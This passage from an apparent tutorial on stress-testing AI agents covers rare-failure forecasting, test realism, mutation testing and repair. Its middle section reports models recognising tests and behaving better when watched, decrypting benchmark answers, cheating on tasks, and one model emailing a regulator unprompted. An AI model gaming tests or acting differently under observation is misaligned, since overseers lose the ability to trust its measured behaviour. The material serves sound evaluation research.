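often rises in a straight line as ln *n* grows. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten riskiest queries in the sample and extend it. An equivalent rule is that each tenfold increase in *n* multiplies −log₁₀ *Q*(*n*) by the same factor. Suppose a test of 1,000 queries gives the first two rows below. The factor is 3/4, which predicts the other two.

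| One query in | −log₁₀ *Q* | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.25 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.69 | 2.1% |

The worst of 100,000 queries should therefore produce the behaviour about once in 50 replies, even if it never appeared in the test. The total risk can be high even when no single query is likely to produce the behaviour. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing it, the chance of seeing it at least once is 63%.

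Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For two Claude models and their base models, they used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50, so some of the misses were much larger. The method underestimated the probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries.

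They also forecast whether system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives a model, would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose actions such as seeking power. Their forecasts for the worst prompt were off by an average of 5 percentage points. However, the tests used multiple-choice questions, and a model may act differently when it has real tools.

The forecasts assume the test queries come from the same distribution as later queries. People who adapt their requests to get around a model's safeguards break that assumption. The method also needs many repeated runs unless the tester can read the probabilities directly from the model. For the booking agent, 100 runs of 1,000 tasks at five minutes each would take 347 days on one computer. A developer could save time by stopping early on tasks that are clearly not among the riskiest.

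Importance sampling can reduce the number of runs needed. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes creating a less safe version of a model by changing its internal activity, collecting replies from that version, and correcting for the difference with importance weights. On benchmarks for misuse and misalignment, this method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The estimate applies to one query at a time, so the tester still needs a realistic set of queries. As in tests of self-driving cars, failures that the altered version rarely produces can ruin the estimate, as *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead describes training the model so that a small sample gives a better forecast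 of its worst results.

### When a model recognizes a test

All these methods rely on the agent behaving the same way in tests as in ordinary use. A language model can often work out that it is being tested, and sometimes which test it is taking. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognized a web-research benchmark and decrypted its answers.

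Language models are recognizing more often that they are being tested. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being in a test significantly more often than earlier models did. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost never recognizing tests to doing so nearly as often as US models within a few months.

A model can also recognize a test without mentioning it, so Anthropic examines internal activity as well. It found signs in 43% of audit records for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a substantive choice. The figures for earlier models were 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The blogger cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company's report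 hardly estimates how far, or in which direction, this changed the model's behaviour. Without that information, a reader cannot tell whether the audit makes the model look too safe or too dangerous.

A small experiment on a related model suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour". The same line reduced Fable 5.1's cheating only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative. Fable 5.2 also cheated on a flawed task from an ordinary benchmark, so its low rate on obvious traps doesn't show that it has stopped cheating.

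Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it does in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. The tests covered long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for those that most often stated a mistaken belief about the test's purpose. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it the purpose of the test changed the results substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was incorrect.

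The results of the two experiments may be consistent. The line that reduced cheating mentioned a benchmark but also included a strong hint about the benchmark's purpose, which was to measure behaviour. Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest that this hint could matter more than the word "benchmark". A tester could check this by trying each part of the line separately.

*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proves that a test score alone cannot show how much an agent's behavior differs between tests and real use. If the booking agent gives improper refunds in 2% of tests, its rate with customers could be 2% or 20%. The paper recommends limiting the claims that developers base on such scores.

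### Making tests more realistic

One response is to make tests harder to distinguish from real use. To measure how well this works, researchers show the model a record of a test and a record of real use, and ask which is more realistic. The realism win rate is the share of comparisons in which the model picks the test record, so a model that cannot tell them apart would produce a rate of about 50%.

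Ahlqvist and colleagues had the auditor write four versions of each message and revise each one twice, using criticism from a copy of the model under test. That copy then chose the most realistic version.

| Model under test | Realism win rate, normal audit | Realism win rate, revised messages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

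For coding tasks, they also ran the model inside the software programmers normally use with it, such as Claude Code. This raised the rate from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6, but only from 0.1% to 3% for GPT-5.5. All the models could still recognize most of the tests when asked to compare them with real use.

More realistic audits can find different failures. Sonnet 4.6 refused openly harmful requests but went along with harm that appeared gradually during routine work. GPT-5.5 behaved better in the realistic audits because many of its earlier failures were drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, in extreme situations that the revised audits left out. Its lower (better) score therefore does not show that realism made the model safer.

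Making a test more realistic can also weaken it. Anthropic's changes in Petri 2.0 cut test recognition in Claude models by a median of 47%, but some models then took fewer unrequested actions, probably because they overlooked opportunities that were now less obvious. In another study, Anthropic gave the auditor real instructions, tool descriptions and code. The realism win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, while the rate of cheating did not change significantly. This is some evidence that unrealistic details had not distorted the measured rate of cheating.

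A tester can measure how knowing a test's purpose affects an agent by running the same scenarios with and without a statement of that purpose. If a booking agent gives improper refunds in 2% of runs with the statement and 10% without it, the 2% figure is clearly unreliable. Equal rates are weaker evidence, because an agent that had already guessed the purpose would behave the same way in both versions.

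## Confirming failures, repairing the agent and testing again

After a search, the tester has a list of failures and usually a theory about them, for example that the booking agent goes wrong when a customer has two bookings. Engineers may spend weeks on a repair based on that theory, so the theory is worth checking first. The tester can easily check a single failure by running the same scenario several more times. If an agent fails at random in 1% of runs, whatever the task, 1,000 runs will produce about ten failures, and nearly all those scenarios will pass when the tester repeats them. A theory about a whole group of tasks is harder to check, because chance alone can make a group look weak.

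### How chance produces a weak spot

Suppose the booking agent fails in 10% of tasks of every kind. The tester sorts the tasks into 20 groups, such as refunds, lost tickets and changed dates, and runs 20 tasks from each. The expected number of failures is two per group, but the actual numbers vary by chance. On average, the worst group has 4.8 failures, a rate of 24%, and two or three groups have none. A tester who reports only the extremes might wrongly write that the agent is bad at changed dates and perfect at refunds.

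An ordinary significance test doesn't help if the tester applies it to each group separately. A group the tester picked in advance has a 4.3% chance of five or more failures, so five failures would count as significant at the usual 5% level. But the chance that at least one of the 20 groups has five or more is 59%. Requiring seven failures cuts this to 4.7% but makes the test more likely to miss real weaknesses. A group with a true failure rate of 25% would reach seven failures only about 21% of the time.

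Running new tasks is simpler. If the tester runs 20 new tasks of the same kind as those in the worst group, the expected number of failures is again two, and five or more would be surprising.

### Choosing on one set of tasks and checking on another

Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents*, turned this idea into a full procedure. (They are not the team behind DreamTest.) It is meant for developers who compare several workflows, which are ways of organizing a language model's steps. Developers often pick the workflow with the best average and then look for kinds of task where its advantage disappears. Luck can influence both choices, so the procedure checks both:

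1. Write down every planned comparison, along with the limits and thresholds.
2. Split the tasks into a discovery set and a confirmation set, keeping all the runs of one task together.
3. On the discovery set, look for the weighting of tasks that most reduces the winner's advantage. The weights may depend only on features that the tester knows before a run, such as the length of the request or the tools it needs. Otherwise, the tester could not apply the same rule to new tasks.
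4. Freeze the rule. Then resample the discovery tasks and repeat the search to see whether it keeps finding a similar rule.
5. Apply the frozen rule to the confirmation set and recalculate the advantage, with a margin of error wide enough to cover all the planned comparisons at once.

If the weights *w* add up to 1, the advantage of workflow A over workflow B is

weighted advantage = sum over all tasks of *w* × (success rate of A − success rate of B)

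A rule that puts most of the weight on a few tasks would depend on luck again, so the procedure also calculates

effective sample size = 1 / (sum of *w*²)

The effective sample size is 40 when 40 tasks have equal weight. It drops to about 14 if four of the tasks share half of the weight and the other 36 share the rest. The experiments required at least 20.

Every planned comparison receives one of five verdicts.

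| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | The claim holds on the confirmation tasks |
| Not confirmed | All the checks pass, but the evidence does not support the claim |
| Failed discovery | No weighting meets the limits |
| Failed feasibility | The frozen rule fails a check on the confirmation set, for example because it relies on too few tasks |
| Abstained | The search finds a different rule each time, so the rule is not worth reusing |

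The procedure can therefore end without any claim, as it did in both of its trials on real agents. Xu and colleagues compared three workflows on 80 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. ReAct alternates between reasoning and using tools. Plan + Verifier adds a plan and has a model check the actions. Confirmation Gate asks for approval before irreversible steps. Each workflow ran twice on each task, for a total of 480 episodes per language model.

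With the model Qwen3-8B, Plan + Verifier beat ReAct by 3.75 percentage points on the 40 discovery tasks, but the two tied on the 40 confirmation tasks. The original lead was only three extra successes in 80 episodes, but many developers would have adopted the workflow because of it. The suspected weak spots were not confirmed either. One rule, chosen because it reduced the advantage on the discovery tasks, gave Plan + Verifier a 13-point lead on the confirmation tasks, with a standard error of 14 points. Of the ten planned claims, two were not confirmed and eight ended in abstention. With a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, a different workflow had the advantage, and again no claims were confirmed.

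These results don't show that the workflows are equally good, because a test with 40 tasks has very little power, or chance of detecting a real effect. Xu and colleagues simulated a workflow that really was ten points worse on the tasks a rule emphasized.

| Confirmation tasks | Effective sample size | Chance of confirming the ten-point difference |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 4–11% |
| 200 | 40 | 14–19% |
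| 200 | 100 | 40–48% |

The higher figure in each row comes from a method that made too many false claims with only 40 tasks, so the lower figure is safer to rely on. At best, a tester with 40 confirmation tasks would miss a ten-point weakness about nine times in ten. Extrapolating from the last row suggests that an 80% chance of finding it would require an effective sample size of roughly 220. In the real trial, low success rates made differences even harder to detect, because all three workflows failed in 104 of the 160 run-task pairs with Qwen3-8B.

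Using separate sets of tasks matters less when there are many tasks. In simulations with 500 tasks, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so 94.4% of the time with separate sets and 91.3% with a single set.

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, propose another check, JANUS. It takes a fixed list of yes/no properties, such as whether a question is long, and compares the error rates on questions with and without each one. It then shuffles the yes/no labels among the questions to see how large a difference chance can produce. A property that stands out is confirmed only if held-out questions also show a difference of at least ten percentage points in the same direction. On 160 artificial questions, JANUS correctly confirmed that Claude Haiku 4.5 made more errors on long chains of lookups (65%) than on short ones (7.5%). It confirmed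 no weaknesses on samples from two public benchmarks. But in simulations with the same sample sizes, it confirmed a real 15-point difference less than 10% of the time, so weaknesses of that size could easily exist in both benchmarks.

Failures are much easier to confirm in simulated scenarios than in handwritten tasks. If a search suggests that the parking agent hits cars when it approaches at an angle, the tester can generate 300 new layouts with angled approaches overnight.

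### Judging the test with planted faults

Confirming failures protects against false findings but doesn't reveal what the test missed. Testers can measure that with mutation testing, in which they plant faults in copies of the agent, called mutants. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the test detects.

The result depends on whether the planted faults resemble real ones. For *μPRL*, a tool for planting faults, Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) examined 2,787 developer posts and code changes and sorted the mistakes they found into 48 types. They used these types to design 15 kinds of mutant, eight of which the tool can produce. All eight are mistakes in training, such as stopping too early or giving future rewards the wrong weight.

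Training involves chance, so a faulty agent can turn out well and a normal one badly. Thomas and colleagues therefore trained ten normal agents and ten copies of each mutant, in pairs that shared random seeds. They ran each pair on the test scenarios and used Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, to compare the numbers of failures. They counted the fault as detected if the mutant failed significantly more often at the 5% level. They left out mutants that they could not tell from normal agents even on the training scenarios. They also left out mutants that failed in more than 90% of the scenarios a normal agent passed, since any test would catch those.

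To find out whether mutation scores can distinguish a strong test from a weak one, they built one of each. For the weak test, they ran 200 random scenarios and kept the 50 in which the normal agent stayed furthest from failure. For the strong test, they used a failure predictor to choose 100 dangerous scenarios.

| Task and training algorithm | Score of the weak test | Score of the strong test |
|---|---|---|
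| CartPole, DQN | 66% | 71% |
| CartPole, PPO | 45% | 55% |
| Lunar Lander, DQN | 31% | 77% |
| Lunar Lander, PPO | 8% | 73% |
| Parking, SAC | 20% | 95% |
| Parking, TQC | 3% | 53% |
| Humanoid, SAC | 0% | 17% |
| Humanoid, TQC | 5% | 10% |

The strong test scored higher every time. In the parking task with SAC, for example, the weak test never detected an agent that had stopped training early, while the strong test detected one in 80% of pairs. Both tests scored between 82% and 100% on mutants from an older tool, RLMutation, so those mutants were too easy to detect to distinguish the two tests.

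Part of the gap may come from the number of scenarios. If the normal agent never fails, the mutant must fail six times for the result to be significant, which is 12% of 50 scenarios but only 6% of 100. Thomas and colleagues also summarize each comparison by its sensitivity, the difference between the two tests' scores divided by the strong test's score. Sensitivity reaches its maximum of 1 for the humanoid trained with SAC, even though the strong test missed 83% of the faults there, so a tester should look at the scores themselves.

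The method needs a lot of computation. Thomas and colleagues trained about 1,700 mutants. Planting faults in a language-model agent is much easier, because the tester can edit its instructions or tools without retraining anything. In *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) made 1,084 such changes to ten systems in which several agents pass requests to one another. Some changes removed a handover, and others broke a tool or lifted a restriction. A test modelled on ordinary benchmarks, with one or two tasks per agent, caught 56% of the faults that changed how the agents worked together and only half of those that let an agent use a forbidden tool.

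Faults of this second kind are hard to notice because the agent still does everything it should. If an agent that answers questions gains the power to change bookings, customers with ordinary questions will see no difference. To catch the fault, the test has to include someone who asks that agent to change a booking. Kahani and Bagherzadeh wrote a larger test that tries every forbidden combination. It caught all the faults, but this means little because they counted only faults that the larger test could detect.

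Even when a test covers a fault, the average pass rate can fail to reveal it. In *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions*, Yadav (2026) planted seven defects in an airline-booking agent and counted a defect as detected if the pass rate fell significantly and by more than ten points. A handwritten set of 50 tasks detected none of them, and an automatically generated set of 90 detected one. For one defect, Yadav removed the tool for cancelling reservations. All three handwritten tasks that needed the tool and had previously passed failed, but the total number of passes rose from 25 to 27 because other tasks happened to go better.

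Such a defect can lower the pass rate by at most *b*/*N*, where *b* is the number of affected tasks that the agent used to pass and *N* is the total number of tasks. Here that is 3/50, or six points, which is below the ten-point threshold, so the defect goes unnoticed. Yadav recommends reporting results for each group of tasks and stating how many tasks cover each requirement. When he looked only at the seven tasks that involved the missing tool, the drop was 43 points. Repeating those tasks three times reduced it to 14 points, because two of the three original passes had been lucky. Results by group are therefore more informative, but small groups need repeated runs.

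### Retraining the agent on its failures

Once the tester has confirmed a weakness, the obvious way to repair a learned agent is to train it on the scenarios it failed. Eniser and colleagues do this while the agent is still learning. Before training starts, they generate 500 or 1,000 pairs of game states, with one state in each pair easier than the other. At 50 points during training, they check the pairs for bug states, where the agent does worse in the easier state, and add these to a collection. States they find repeatedly are added several times, so training uses them more often.

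Each training episode then starts from a bug state with probability

*p* = *α* × (1 − Δ)

Here Δ is the average change in reward from one episode to the next, as a share of the highest reward, and *α* is usually 0.5. If three episodes earn 80, 100 and 90 points, the changes are 0.2 and 0.1, so Δ is 0.15 and *p* is about 0.43. When rewards change a lot between episodes, the agent practises less on bug states and more on ordinary starts.

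Eniser and colleagues compared agents with similar rewards from this method and from normal training in six simple games and driving tasks. The method led to clearly fewer bug states in two tasks, slightly fewer in two others and mixed results in the rest. It also produced high-reward agents slightly less often. Eniser and colleagues counted bugs in the same pool of states that supplied the practice, so some of the improvement may be memorization. They warn of this danger for tasks with few bugs, and used a lower *α* in one such task.

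What the agent learns from its failures also matters. *LEAF* (2026) describes robots that learned by imitating recorded episodes. When the training data also included failed episodes, labelled as failures, one robot policy completed two of 31 unfamiliar tasks within three attempts, compared with seven without them. The numbers are small, but two other comparisons on unfamiliar tasks went the same way. *AeroRSI* (2026), which covers drones that follow spoken-style directions, uses corrected actions instead. A policy trained only on corrections starts to make unnecessary ones, such as turning too often, so the method mixes in ordinary stretches of successful flights.

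### Testing the repaired agent

Kang and colleagues measured such side effects in July 2026, after comparing six search methods. They repaired the BipedalWalker agent, the two-legged robot, separately for each method, using the crashes that method had found. For each repair, they mixed 10,000 steps from crashes with 90,000 ordinary steps and gave each crash step ten times the weight, so about half of what the agent practised on came from crashes.

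They then repeated the 12-hour search with the same method, ran searches with the other methods, and tested each repaired agent on 1,000 random scenarios they had set aside. The original agent failed in 1.6% of these scenarios.

| Source of the crashes used for repair | Crashes found by the same method | Crashes found by random testing | Failure rate in 1,000 random scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| QDFuzz | −41.5% | +15.1% | 1.9% |
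| MDPFuzz | −19.5% | −10.7% | 1.3% |
| G-Model | −14.1% | +27.6% | 1.3% |
| SeqDivFuzz | −11.8% | −17.5% | 1.6% |
| Random testing | −8.1% | −8.1% | 2.6% |
| CureFuzz | 0% | +47.8% | 1.7% |

A tester who only repeated the same search would rate the repair with QDFuzz's crashes best, because that search found 41.5% fewer crashes. But the failure rate on ordinary scenarios rose from 1.6% to 1.9%. Kang and colleagues report that in 1.5% of all 1,000 scenarios, the repaired agent failed where the original had passed. The repair therefore fixed 12 of the 16 original failures and introduced 15 new ones.

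Training the agent on CureFuzz's crashes had the worst side effect. Random testing then found 47.8% more crashes than before, while CureFuzz found exactly as many. Kang and colleagues suspect that CureFuzz's crashes were too unusual to be good training material. Only training on SeqDivFuzz's crashes reduced the number of crashes found by each of the six methods.

Some of the differences in the table are unreliable. The difference between 16 and 19 failures in 1,000 could easily be due to chance, and Kang and colleagues give no margin of error for any repair. After the repair that used crashes from random testing, a new random search found fewer crashes, but the failure rate in the 1,000 scenarios rose. Both columns should reflect ordinary performance, so either 1,000 scenarios were too few or the two sets of scenarios differed in some way. A tester needs about 30,000 random episodes for each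 version to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a failure rate of 1.6% from one of 1.9%. At the speed of Kang and colleagues' random testing, that would have taken less than an hour.

Even so, the experiment gives good reason not to judge a repair by repeating the search that supplied the failures. A repaired agent needs a search with a different method and a test on ordinary scenarios. For the parking agent, the tester can proceed in this order:

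1. Rerun the recorded failures. If many remain, the repair has not worked and further tests can wait.
2. Rerun a large sample of scenarios that the old version passed, to find new failures.
3. Search with a method that did not supply any training data.
4. Run fresh random scenarios from the operating distribution and compare the failure rate with the old version's.

Engineers need to generate new random scenarios after every round of repairs. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept a new version whenever it scored higher on a fixed set of tasks. After the first rewrite, most proposed changes were harmful, but some scored well by luck. The final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on new tasks when the set had 16 tasks, and one to five points higher when it had 256.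 Engineers who keep adjusting an agent until it passes the same tests are selecting in the same way. Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and last versions on 64 tasks never used for selection removes the bias on average, although a single estimate is still off by about six points.

### What to put in the test report

The report should make clear what the tester looked for, how hard they searched, and which areas nobody searched. The table gives an invented example for ten days of testing the parking agent on one computer.

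| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Agent and scenario space | Version 4.2; 24 numbers for each layout, one pedestrian, camera tilt up to two degrees; limits taken from a month of recordings |
| Oracle | Failure if the car touches a pedestrian or comes within 30 centimetres while moving; checked on 20 staged episodes |
| Budget | 28,800 episodes, of which 23,040 went to five guided searches |
| Random baseline | 5,760 random episodes without a failure, so a rate below about 1 in 1,900 with 95% confidence |
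| Distinct failures | 212 failing episodes in three groups, with one recording from each |
| Confirmation | 300 new layouts per group; two groups confirmed, one not |
| Untested regions | Rain, darkness, children, more than one pedestrian, camera tilt above two degrees |

The number of failing episodes means little without the grouping. The report should also explain how the tester formed the groups, since a finer division produces more groups. It should give the scenario and random seed for each failure.

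In the report's confirmation section, the tester should list every theory they tried, including those that failed, because one confirmed weakness out of two theories is much stronger evidence than one out of 50. If no weakness was confirmed, the tester should state how large one would have to be for the test to detect it. The section should also include the results of any planted faults, which help the reader interpret a test that confirmed nothing.

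Untested regions are the easiest item to leave out of the report. The tester can find many of them by comparing the conditions the search covered with records from ordinary use. If 3% of real parking manoeuvres take place in the rain and the simulator has no rain, the reported failure rate applies to at most the other 97%. The owner could then keep the agent switched off in the rain until someone has tested it in those conditions.
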